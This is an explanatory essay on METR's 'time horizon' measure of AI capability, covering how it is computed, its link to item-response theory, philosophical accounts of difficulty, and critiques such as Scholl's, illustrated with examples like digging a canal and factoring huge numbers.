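# Task completion time as a common unit of difficulty across domains

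## Human completion time and the time horizon

Human completion time is how long a person with relevant skill takes to finish a task successfully. People who test AI systems use it to measure difficulty, so a bug that takes a programmer eight hours to fix counts as harder than one that takes ten minutes. They usually rate an AI by its time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that the AI completes with 50% probability. An AI with a time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, more often at shorter tasks, and less often at longer ones.

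METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published the measure in March 2025. It has since become one of the most widely quoted numbers about AI. Part of its appeal is that an hour of work is easier to understand than a score of 71% on a specialist exam. Because work in any trade can be measured in hours, readers are also tempted to apply the figure to every sort of work, from fixing software to persuading a head of state. Whether it applies that broadly is disputed.

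### Why METR wanted a new measure

AI researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which they count an AI's successes. As developers improve their systems, scores approach the maximum and the benchmark becomes "saturated", meaning it no longer shows which systems are better. Someone then writes a harder benchmark, but its percentages have no fixed relation to the old ones. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said that anyone could see AI had improved a lot by comparing the simple test problems of 2017 with the much harder ones of 2025, but that there was no single axis on which to plot the improvement.

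Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, make two more complaints about benchmarks. Many benchmarks consist of artificial puzzles that nobody would pay to have solved. Some benchmark makers also remove every question that current AIs can already answer, which skews comparisons with people.

High scores were also hard to interpret. In early 2025 the best AIs beat experts on most exam-style questions but could not reliably do the work of a remote office assistant. The announcement of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that this was because AI agents seemed to have more trouble with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. If so, whether an AI completes a task should depend a good deal on the task's length.

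METR credits an earlier version of the idea to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who in 2023 suggested comparing AI systems with human experts working under a time limit. He called a system a "t-AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence and t for an amount of time, if it beats most human experts given time t on most cognitive tasks. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects and answer trivia questions, a one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI would have to found companies and make new scientific discoveries. Ngo's scale covers most cognitive tasks and compares the AI's work with what an expert produces within the time limit. METR instead lets the expert finish, records the time taken, and checks only whether the AI passes the same test. This made the idea measurable, but on a much narrower set of tasks.

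### How METR computes a horizon

Measuring a time horizon starts with a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks that both people and AIs attempt. Kwa and colleagues drew a total of 170 tasks from three sets.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick, from four file names, the file most likely to contain a password |
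| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours each | Repair a language model after someone has scrambled the numbers that stand for its words |

The shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, and language models from before 2023 fail practically all of them, so METR wrote the easier SWAA tasks to place GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) on the scale. Every task in the suite comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. The tasks are self-contained, so an outsider can do them without knowing a particular company's code. The suite has since grown to 228 tasks.

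METR then needs a human time for each task, so it pays people, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks while being timed. Most are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. For the HCAST tasks, they work in the same computing environment as the AIs and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. METR's own staff did the very short SWAA tasks through a web page with a more precise timer, because a few seconds of fumbling would last longer than a two-second task.

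People differ a lot in speed, so METR combines the successful times for a task with a geometric mean, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one baseliner needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while an ordinary average would be two and a half. This keeps one very slow person from dominating the rating. METR leaves out failed attempts, which is contentious. ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that taking them into account raises horizons by 28–47%. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on its researchers' estimates. RE-Bench instead fixes the time at eight hours and uses the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark.

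METR then connects the AI to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results, and has it attempt each task about eight times. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For each task, METR now has a human time t and the share of attempts the AI passed.

The last step is to draw a curve through those points. METR uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, two statisticians at Berkeley who reanalysed METR's data, the formula is

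log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's probability of success on a task of human time t. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. It is zero when the two chances are equal and positive when the AI is more likely to pass. Because log₂(t) goes up by one each time t doubles, the slope β is the amount the log-odds fall with every doubling of human time. If β is large, the probability of success falls sharply over a narrow range of task lengths, and if it is close to zero, human time barely predicts whether the AI will succeed. α sets how good the AI is overall. METR chooses the α and β that best fit each AI's results, giving each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

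To find the horizon, set p to one half. The left-hand side becomes zero, so log₂(t) = α/β, and the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose an AI has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, which makes α about 3.54 when t is in minutes. A 30-minute task is one doubling below the horizon, so the log-odds are +0.6 and the predicted success rate is about 65%. A two-hour task is one doubling above, so the log-odds are −0.6 and the predicted success rate is about 35%. At four hours, it is 23%. The predicted success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at 60 minutes.

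The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. An 80% success rate requires log-odds of about 1.39, which in this example puts the task 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, at roughly 12 minutes. An AI with a "one-hour horizon" is therefore dependable only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes, even by the fairly weak standard of 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

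On the original suite, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the leading AIs doubled roughly every seven months. In March 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. Individual figures are much less certain than the trend. For example, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

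### The debt to item-response theory

Examiners have long had a version of METR's problem. A pupil's mark depends on both the pupil's ability and the exam's difficulty, and the marks alone do not separate the two. Item-response theory is a family of statistical methods that estimates both together from the pattern of who got which questions right. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) gives the common two-parameter form, in which the log-odds of a correct answer are a(θ − b), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. If the test-takers are AIs, b is a task's latent difficulty, inferred entirely from which AIs succeed.

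The drawback is that the estimated abilities and difficulties have no meaning outside the data, since adding five to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. METR avoided this by using the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, b, instead of estimating it, so an AI's ability comes out in minutes or hours. This also lets METR compute each AI's horizon without using other AIs' results. Nguyen and Fithian regard anchoring difficulty to an outside scale as the key idea of the method.

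One drawback of basing difficulty on human time is that METR's formula gives an AI the same predicted success rate on any two one-hour tasks, however AIs actually perform on them. Ordinary item-response theory estimates difficulty from the results, so two one-hour tasks can have very different difficulties. METR's formula instead assumes from the start that difficulty increases with the logarithm of human time. Researchers can check this assumption against the data afterwards, but only for the kinds of task in the suite.

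### What the number does not mean

In a note on common misreadings, METR (2026) describes an AI's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The name is slightly unfortunate, because it sounds like a measure of how long the AI itself works. The horizon measures neither how long an AI takes to finish a task nor how long it can run unattended. AIs are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts current results. An AI with a two-hour horizon might therefore finish a two-hour task in fifteen minutes, while another AI might run all night and produce nothing.

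The 50% in an AI's time horizon falls somewhere between meaning that the AI can do half of all tasks of that length and meaning that it has an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So the 50% describes an AI's overall success rate on tasks near its horizon better than it describes its chance of success on most of those tasks individually.

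METR also restricts what counts as one task. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one and finish them all within an hour. The parts of a long task have to depend on each other, as when someone debugs a complicated system and each repair exposes a fault they can understand only if they remember the earlier repairs.

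### From software to everything

METR makes fairly modest claims for the measure. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with some general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues state that a horizon is always specific to a domain, a set of tasks and the baseliners' level of skill, and they expect different horizons in research mathematics, computational biology or law. METR says that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do every intellectual task a person can do in two hours.

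Rein told AXRP that METR chose software because it worries most about AI that speeds up AI research, AI companies concentrate on these fields anyway, and a program can check the answers. These reasons are sensible, but none is evidence that an hour of programming is as hard as an hour of something else.

METR has not always been so careful. Its 2025 announcement presented the method as a way to track improvement across "diverse domains", and projected that within two to four years "generalist autonomous agents" would handle a wide range of week-long tasks. By April 2026 the chart of horizons against release dates had become an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The critic Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that people who share the chart go further, taking it to show that AI may soon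 replace a large part of all knowledge workers. On that reading, the software tasks are just a convenient sample, and the hours on the vertical axis measure the difficulty of any task. The objection to it is that tasks are difficult in different ways, which a single measure of time can't capture.

In an interview with Rein, the host, Daniel Filan, raised a small version of that objection. Filan compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple type of differential equation. Both take perhaps a couple of minutes for people who can do them, yet most of us would call the equation harder because far fewer people can solve it. Rein did not dispute this, and replied that METR wants to factor out how much expertise a task needs. Many benchmarks already test expertise, and AIs do very well on them. Rein hopes human time tracks something closer to the number of actions a task requires, and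 so "something like agency more broadly", but called this "still very much an open area".

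## What it means to call time a common unit of difficulty

If most of us would call one of the two tasks in Filan's example harder, even though both take the same couple of minutes, we must have some idea of difficulty that isn't time. Anyone who says that hours measure difficulty needs to explain that idea. Otherwise a two-hour task is harder than a one-hour task by definition, and no evidence could count for or against the measure.

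### Effort and the chance of failure

Philosophers came to difficulty indirectly, by asking what makes something an achievement. Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) was the first to discuss difficulty at length. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a summary of the book, Bradford (2016) argues that difficulty explains why winning at chess is an achievement and winning the lottery isn't, and why tying your shoelaces isn't usually an achievement but can be if you have only one arm. The book defines a difficult task as one that requires enough intense effort.

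Tasks require effort for many reasons. Some are physically exhausting, while others call for several skills at once or a lot of knowledge. Bradford thinks effort is the one thing all difficult tasks have in common. If so, digging a ditch and proving a theorem are difficult in the same sense, however different they feel, which gives some support to the idea of a common unit. But that unit would be effort rather than time, and an hour of work can take a lot of effort or hardly any.

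Bradford did not want a very long stretch of minimal effort to outrank an hour of very intense effort, so she counts only effort above a threshold of intensity, as the philosopher Hasko von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford*. Suppose we score effort from zero to ten and set the threshold at five. Forty hours of filing papers at an effort of two adds up to far more effort than one hour of rock climbing at eight, but none of the filing counts. *Agents and Achievement*, an essay on the book, quotes Bradford's measure as "intense eff-minutes", which appears to mean intensity multiplied by time. On this view, time contributes to difficulty, but ranking tasks by time would be correct only if they differed much more in length than in intensity.

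Human completion time also includes delays that have little to do with the task. Hassan (2015), in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*, discusses Bradford's example of two novelists who write equally good books, one of whom loses his house and several months of work in a fire. The fire makes his book take longer, but Hassan distinguishes such obstacles from the difficulty of writing a good novel. METR can avoid most such delays by giving its baseliners the same working computers, but they are harder to avoid when the task is writing a novel.

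Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, objects that effort alone can't account for difficulty. An amateur footballer may try as hard as Lionel Messi, but Messi does more difficult things. Olympic dives are officially ranked by difficulty, and the ranking doesn't follow effort, since even dives that all demand a diver's full concentration differ in difficulty. Von Kriegstein therefore adds another kind of difficulty, a low chance of success. The relevant chance is that of a common reference group, such as adults of average ability, rather than the performer's own. Otherwise nothing Messi does easily would count as difficult.

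The two accounts can rank the same tasks in opposite orders. In one of von Kriegstein's examples, a dying boy asks his father to chop down a tree, cut it into firewood and build a bonfire, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in her weekend softball game. The father knows how to do the job, but it will take a lot of intense effort. The mother will try no harder than she would have anyway, yet she will probably fail. The father's task is therefore more difficult if difficulty is effort, while the mother's is more difficult if difficulty is a low chance of success.

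Human time ranks these tasks the same way effort does, since felling and splitting a tree probably takes longer than a game of softball. METR's procedure would hide the mother's problem altogether because it averages only the successful times. It would record the length of a game in which somebody hit two home runs and leave out the games in which nobody did.

One could also count the time spent on failed attempts. If each attempt takes time t and succeeds with probability p, a person will spend t/p on average to get one success. If a two-hour game goes to plan one time in fifty, one success takes 100 hours on average, which makes the home runs much harder than the firewood. But this works only if people can try again as often as they like, with the same chance each time, and Peter's mother has only one game.

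Neither account has won general agreement. Malte Hendrickx, in *Difficulty* (2025), notes that a competent adult can reliably multiply 1,237 by 1,923 on paper, yet this is more difficult than multiplying 12 by 13. Rolling a six, by contrast, is unlikely but not difficult. Hendrickx proposes that a task's difficulty is the share of a person's capacity for deliberate mental control that it takes up, which would explain why tasks get easier as we learn to do parts of them automatically. Dunkle, in *Difficulty, effort, and ability* (2025), instead defines difficulty by the level of ability a task requires. This is close to how item-response theory treats exam questions, and it fits Filan's example, because fewer people are able to solve the differential equation.

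*Give Me a Challenge or Give Me a Raise* (Alekseev, 2021) defines one task as more difficult than another if it takes more effort to reach the same chance of success. Replacing effort with time suggests a sensible measure of difficulty, the number of hours a person would have to work to have, say, an 80% chance of success. METR's human times instead measure how long the people who succeeded took.

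Difficulty is not the same thing as time on any of these accounts. Time could still be a good measure of difficulty if the two vary together closely enough, much as the height of a column of mercury is a good measure of temperature. People who say that time measures difficulty may be making any of three claims.

### The proxy, order and ratio claims

The weakest claim, the proxy claim, is that human time predicts whether an AI will succeed. To refute it for some kind of work, a researcher would have to test the AI on tasks of very different lengths and show that it fails short tasks about as often as long ones. One failure on a five-minute task wouldn't be enough, because the claim is about averages.

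The proxy claim can also hold within each of two fields but fail when someone pools them. Suppose an AI has a time horizon of four hours in programming and two minutes in another field, with a slope of 0.6 in both. It would have about a 77% chance of completing a one-hour programming task and a 5% chance of completing a one-hour task in the other field. Human time would help predict the AI's success within each field, but someone who knew only that a task took a human an hour could not tell whether the AI was likely to complete it.

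The order claim is that tasks that take people longer are more difficult. Testing it requires a way to rank difficulty without using time, such as how often skilled people fail, or latent difficulty. A single pair in which the quicker task is harder would refute the claim as a strict rule, though probably nobody holds it as one. Hitting a home run is such a quick but hard task, if difficulty means a low chance of success. The looser claim, that longer tasks are usually harder, would be false if the longer task were the easier one in about half of a large sample of pairs.

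Some apparent counterexamples fall outside METR's measure because METR doesn't add independent problems together into one long task. For example, the philosopher Doug Portmore, whom von Kriegstein quotes, observed that doing a set of very simple sums on paper takes more effort than using a calculator and is more tedious, but isn't more difficult. Enough of these sums would take a week without being difficult at all.

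The order claim supports the proxy claim only if the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AIs, which should then fail at them more often. Bradford and her critics agree that difficulty is always relative to some individual or group, and that for any task we find difficult we can imagine an alien who would find it easy. Human time could rank tasks perfectly by their difficulty for programmers and still be a poor guide to their difficulty for an AI.

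Tasks may not have a single difficulty ranking. *Can we measure effort in cognitive tasks* proposes using additive conjoint measurement, a theory of when the pattern of people's results justifies putting them on a numerical scale. One of its conditions is that everyone finds the same tasks harder, which should hold if success depends on a single ability and a single difficulty that combine by addition. If one AI does better on legal tasks than on programming tasks and another does the reverse, no single difficulty rating can be right for both, whether it is based on hours or anything else.

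The ratio claim is that a task that takes humans twice as long is twice as difficult. Someone who says that an AI with a two-hour horizon can do tasks twice as hard as an AI with a one-hour horizon can is making this claim. It requires much more than ranking tasks by difficulty. A 20°C day is warmer than a 10°C day but not twice as warm, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. "Twice as difficult" is meaningful only if difficulty has a true zero and, on the most natural reading, if two equally difficult tasks add up to one that is twice as difficult.

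Dunkle doubts that difficulties add up like this. If they did, a series of easy actions would become difficult just by being long, and gathering firewood one piece at a time could be harder than carrying it all in one trip. Typing up a manuscript also gets harder when there is less time, though the ratio claim implies the opposite. Dunkle concludes that difficulty is "better treated as a rate than as a unit", more like speed than distance.

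METR's formula doesn't support the ratio claim either. It uses log₂(t) as the difficulty, so the ratio between two tasks' difficulties depends on the unit of time and has no meaning. With t in minutes, a two-minute task and a four-minute task have difficulties of 1 and 2. With t in seconds, they have difficulties of about 6.9 and 7.9. The difference is 1 in both cases. METR assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from two minutes to four or from eight hours to sixteen.

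Researchers could test one version of the ratio claim, in which "twice as difficult" means twice the odds of failure. In METR's formula, each doubling of human time multiplies those odds by e^β, where β is the slope. The odds double only if β equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With a slope of 0.6, they rise by a factor of about 1.8. This version would therefore fail if slopes were well away from 0.69 or differed greatly between fields.

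### Scholl's argument against a common unit

Adam Scholl, a writer on LessWrong, made the best-known case against using time this way. Scholl (2025), in *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, takes METR to be hoping for an "omnibenchmark", which would rate roughly any AI on roughly any task by how long the task takes people. He asks whether Roald Amundsen's three-year voyage through the Northwest Passage was three-fifths as hard as the five years Claude Shannon needed to discover information theory, and he doubts that the question has a sensible answer. His argument has roughly this form:

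1. Tasks are difficult in several ways, for example physically, computationally, interpersonally or scientifically.
2. A common unit of difficulty needs a stable exchange rate between those ways.
3. Human time does not supply one.
4. Therefore human time can't be used to compare performance across domains.

An exchange rate would be the number of hours of negotiation that are as difficult as one hour of digging. A stable rate would be the same across people and AIs, and for both short and long tasks.

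Tasks are difficult for different reasons, but it is less obvious that they are difficult in different senses. Bradford would answer that digging and negotiating both demand effort, and Hendrickx also reduces difficulty to one underlying quantity. The case of Peter's parents is fairly good evidence against Bradford, since we can say that the mother's task is more difficult while knowing that the father's takes more effort. But even if Bradford is right, her theory helps METR little, because the common unit of difficulty would be intense effort, which baseliners' timesheets don't record.

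Whether we need an exchange rate between domains depends on what we use the unit for. We need a fixed rate to say that a legal task is exactly twice as difficult as a programming task. A rough rate is enough to say that it is more difficult, if the tasks' times differ enough. Negotiating a treaty for a month is harder than digging for a minute at any plausible rate. We can predict success without any rate, just as a child's age predicts both height and reading ability although nobody knows how many centimetres correspond to a year of progress in reading.

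The obvious way to use time as a common unit of difficulty is to treat an hour's work in one trade as equal in difficulty to an hour's work in any other. But two one-hour tasks can differ in how intensely people have to work, how often they fail and how few people have the skill to try. These differences are probably larger between trades than within one. Scholl accepts that many tasks get harder as they get longer, all else equal, but thinks all else is rarely equal. METR's suite comes closer than most collections to holding all else equal because most of its tasks, unlike ditch-digging and diplomacy, are similar kinds of work done by people with similar training, in this case on computers.

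Researchers could also try to derive an exchange rate from the AIs' results. Suppose an AI has a horizon of two hours in programming and 20 minutes in law. For that AI, a two-hour programming task is as difficult as a 20-minute legal task, in the sense that it has an even chance at either, so the rate is 6:1. But the rate may be different for later AIs. If programming horizons double every four months and legal horizons double every year, then a year later the horizons will be 16 hours in programming and 40 minutes in law, a rate of 24:1. A commenter on Scholl's post pointed out that when METR looked at a broader range of activities, it did find horizons growing at different speeds, though the growth was exponential in other domains too.

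Scholl's argument therefore refutes the ratio claim for tasks from different domains. It also removes most of the reason to believe the order claim for such tasks, except when one is enormously longer than another. It doesn't apply to the proxy claim, which requires no exchange rate, and it doesn't refute the order claim within a single field, where tasks are more alike.

His conclusion is also a little too broad. Saying that an AI can do two-hour programming tasks but only 20-minute legal ones compares its performance across domains, which helps anyone deciding which work to give it. But this compares amounts of human labour and doesn't show which work is more difficult.

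### Newton, scaling laws and canoes

Scholl suggests also checking whether a measure of AI agency helps describe how people differ, since people are the only good example we have of capable agents. Isaac Newton was unusually productive in science and James Watt in engineering, but Scholl says he can't imagine how the "time horizon" of their minds would describe what was special about them.

One commenter called this an apt question but said that failing the check wouldn't mean much, because AIs may have different limits from people. Working memory, the amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, is closely related to how well people think in general. But among aliens with far larger working memories, differences in memory might hardly affect how well they think, because something else would limit them. Similarly, time horizons might distinguish AIs from each other without distinguishing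 Newton from his neighbours. Scholl replied that AI minds may well be different, but that we have little idea how, so people remain our main source of evidence. He considered the check useful but not a requirement.

The commenter is right that failing the check isn't fatal, but this defence weakens the case for measuring difficulty in hours. If people and AIs struggle for different reasons, the time a person needs reflects human limits, and we have less reason to expect it to predict how difficult the task is for an AI. The commenter drew this conclusion too, writing that good proxies for human capability won't carry over to AIs or the other way round. The only remaining reason to trust human time would be that it has worked on the tasks tested so far.

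Another commenter was satisfied with that reason and compared METR's trend to scaling laws, which describe how a language model gets better at predicting text as its developers use more computing power, data and model parameters. Better text prediction has also made models better at a wide range of other tasks, though nobody has a solid theory of why. The commenter argued that one could write much the same post against scaling laws, and that a trend can be accurate even if time is an incoherent concept.

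Scholl answered that scaling laws have more evidence than the horizon trend, and that it's also unclear what scaling laws imply about when AI will reach a given ability. A third participant reviewed METR's own checks on whether its results generalise and found that they barely address Scholl's concerns, since nearly all the tasks were still easy-to-grade software tasks.

Later results have supported the trend. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, horizons should have taken about 19 months to rise from o3's level to Claude Opus 4.6's, but they took less than 15. The margins of error are wide and METR had added tasks to the suite, but this rise would be surprising if the early trend had been a fluke. A commenter also argued that horizons track something outside the benchmark, because people began to leave whole programs to AI, or "vibe code", at about the time one would have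 predicted from the horizons.

Still, the comparison with scaling laws justifies less than it may seem to. The proxy claim is about whether a given AI does worse on longer tasks, which is a different matter from a steady rise in horizons from one AI to the next. Nobody thinks that the error in a model's text predictions is a unit of difficulty, so defending human time in the same way means giving up the order and ratio claims and relying on the data, which so far come mostly from software.

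Scholl doesn't rule out a defence of that kind. He grants that a measure can be useful without describing anything fundamental, as long as it varies predictably with what we care about. His example is Raven's Matrices, a test in which people pick the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Few of us need to complete patterns of shapes, but people's scores help predict how well they will do at quite different mental tasks. Scholl says time horizons might be like this, but he thinks the case for it is weak. Psychologists could establish the value of Raven's Matrices by giving people both the puzzles and other tests. To do the same for time horizons, researchers would need to show that AIs with longer horizons on METR's suite also do better at the very different kinds of work people want to forecast.

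Scholl likens forecasting the most dangerous AI abilities from time horizons to predicting when people would reach the moon from Stone Age canoeing records. He accepts that simple abilities generally come before advanced ones, as canoes came before spaceships. If an AI can't work a mouse cursor, it probably can't redesign itself either. But we can't predict from this order how long the advanced abilities will take to arrive. For that, we would need to know that the simple and advanced abilities lie on the same scale and how far apart they are.

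METR's forecasts depend on how the difficulty of an hour's work compares across domains. As Scholl describes them, they suggest that AI might largely automate AI research once its horizon reaches tens of hours, and might be able to do catastrophic harm to society at a horizon of one month. If the work of causing a catastrophe is harder per hour than writing software, an AI could reach a one-month horizon on software tasks long before it became that dangerous. If that work is easier per hour, the AI would become that dangerous before its software horizon reached one month. Even a steady trend in METR's software results can't settle which is true, because those results don't compare the difficulty of the two kinds of work.

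## Physical, computational, interpersonal and scientific difficulty

Scholl bases his argument in *The “Length” of “Horizons”* on the premise that tasks are difficult in several ways. He gives four examples: shovelling a canal across Mexico by yourself, factoring the first trillion digits of π, convincing Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism. He doubts that anyone could sensibly state all four difficulties in hours, but he doesn't try to. Hours are a poor measure of difficulty for a different reason in each case.

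### Shovelling a canal across Mexico

Mexico is narrowest at the Isthmus of Tehuantepec, where about 200 km of land separate the Gulf of Mexico from the Pacific. Suppose the canal is 100 m wide and 20 m deep, and ignore the hills. The digger has to remove 400 million cubic metres of earth, which at 2,000 kg per cubic metre comes to 800 billion kg. On average the earth starts 10 m below the surface, so the energy needed to lift it out is

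800 billion kg × 9.8 m/s² × 10 m ≈ 7.8 × 10¹³ joules

A fit person can do about 75 watts of useful work through an eight-hour day, or 2.16 million joules. At that rate, the canal would take one person about 36 million days, which is about 290 million working hours, or 100,000 years without a day off.

The true figure would be higher, since this estimate leaves out breaking up rock and carrying the earth away. But the conversion is sound, because digging twice as much earth takes twice as long and digging none takes no time. The ratio claim, that a task taking twice as long is twice as difficult, therefore looks right for digging.

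Hours of digging work as a measure of difficulty because they stand for energy, but they also depend on the digger's power. Someone who could keep up 100 watts would finish in 75,000 years, while a machine working at 75 kilowatts would need only a century of eight-hour days to lift the same earth to the same height. Hours with a shovel are a good unit for comparing one ditch with another, but they don't help us compare a ditch with a mathematical proof, which requires hardly any energy.

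METR's rule against combining independent problems into one long task makes the canal even harder to rate. If a shovelful weighs 5 kg, the canal takes 160 billion shovelfuls at six or seven seconds each. The shovelfuls aren't fully independent, since somebody has to remove the top layer first, but a thousand crews could each dig their own 200 m. So the canal is either one task of 290 million hours or a task of a few seconds repeated 160 billion times.

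The longer rating is about 24.5 doublings above the 12-hour horizon that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6. At seven months per doubling, an AI would reach it in about 14 years. That doesn't mean an AI will then be able to dig a canal with a shovel. METR doesn't suggest this, and warns that horizons are specific to a domain. But anyone who treats hours as a common unit of difficulty would have to accept this unreasonable forecast.

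The canal also shows why person-hours and calendar time differ. A hundred thousand people could dig it in about a year, because diggers hardly need to talk to each other. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that workers and months are interchangeable only for work of this kind, such as reaping wheat or picking cotton. Adding people does not shorten a task that can't be divided, such as a pregnancy, which takes nine months.

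Brooks thought most programming was more like the pregnancy. New people need training, and everyone has to keep their part of the program compatible with everyone else's. A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 45 pairs for a team of ten and 190 for a team of twenty. If a program takes one person 1,000 hours, and each member of a team must spend ten hours talking with every colleague, ten people would finish in 190 hours, 100 of them programming and 90 talking. Twenty people would need 240 hours, 50 programming and 190 talking. This is a simple case of Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

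In this example, the same program takes 1,000 person-hours if one person writes it, 1,900 if ten do, and 4,800 if twenty do. METR can avoid this ambiguity as long as its tasks are short enough for one person. For a task that realistically needs a team, the number of hours depends on both the task and how the work is organised.

### Factoring a trillion-digit number

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to make it, as 3 and 5 make 15. The most natural reading of Scholl's second example is to write the first trillion digits of π as one whole number and factor it. This is hard because it takes so many arithmetical steps, and how many depends on the number's length.

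The simplest method is to try dividing by every prime up to the number's square root. For a 250-digit number that can mean primes of up to 125 digits, far too many to try. The best general method for large numbers on ordinary computers is the general number field sieve, which collects many smaller relations between numbers and combines them to reveal the factors. As *Integer Factorization* (2025) explains, the expected number of steps to factor a number N is roughly

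exp( (64/9)^(1/3) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. The full formula has a correction that shrinks as N grows, so this version is better for comparing the costs of two numbers than for predicting the cost of one. The cost grows far more slowly than with trial division, but still much faster than the number of digits.

Factoring records show roughly how much computation is needed. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of numbers, each the product of two large secret primes, as a challenge to codebreakers. *Factorization of RSA-250* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) reported that factoring a 250-digit number from the list took about 2,700 core-years, the work one processor core would do in 2,700 years. A 240-digit number had taken about 1,000 core-years, so ten more digits multiplied the computation by 2.7, almost exactly as the formula predicts.

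The record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 260-digit RSA-260. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, a member of the earlier team said that factoring RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250, or about 8,000 core-years. Lu used the same algorithm but ran it on graphics processors (GPUs), and AI coding agents helped speed up the software. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that the whole computation used about 13 GPU-years (4,900 GPU-days) and that the main part took about two weeks. NDTV Profit's *Has AI Lab Cracked 2048-Bit RSA Encryption?* (2026) reports that, also in September, an engineer at Anthropic showed that its AI Claude could factor RSA-896, which is about ten digits longer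 than RSA-260.

None of these figures is a human time. A 2.1-gigahertz processor core performs 2.1 billion steps per second. A person doing the same steps with pencil and paper, at one per second, would take nearly six trillion years to factor RSA-250. Someone with free software and a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of rented GPUs might do it in weeks. METR would have to choose one of these as the human time. The second is more sensible, but it leaves out most of the computation and mainly measures how long the person spends getting software to run.

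Even the sensible choice fails for the number Scholl had in mind. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that a 2,048-bit number, which has 617 digits and is the minimum size now recommended for encryption, would take around ten billion times as much effort to factor as RSA-260. For a trillion digits, the formula gives about 10^102,800 steps. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had been a computer doing 10²⁰ steps a second since the Big Bang, together they would have done about 10¹¹⁸ steps by now. A few small prime factors of the number formed by the digits of π could probably be found quickly, but dividing them out would almost certainly leave a number nearly as long to factor.

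So a task stated in one line can require more hours than any person or machine could ever work. One can still divide 10^102,800 steps by some number of steps per hour and call the result the task's difficulty.

The estimate also assumes that nobody finds a better method. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described a factoring algorithm for quantum computers that would need roughly 10²⁷ steps for a trillion-digit number. This removes over 100,000 zeros from the estimate without changing the task, although no quantum computer is close to the size required. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast method for ordinary computers, but NDTV Profit reports that nobody has publicly demonstrated a break of 2,048-bit encryption. The estimated hours reflect only the best known method, and a much easier one may exist.

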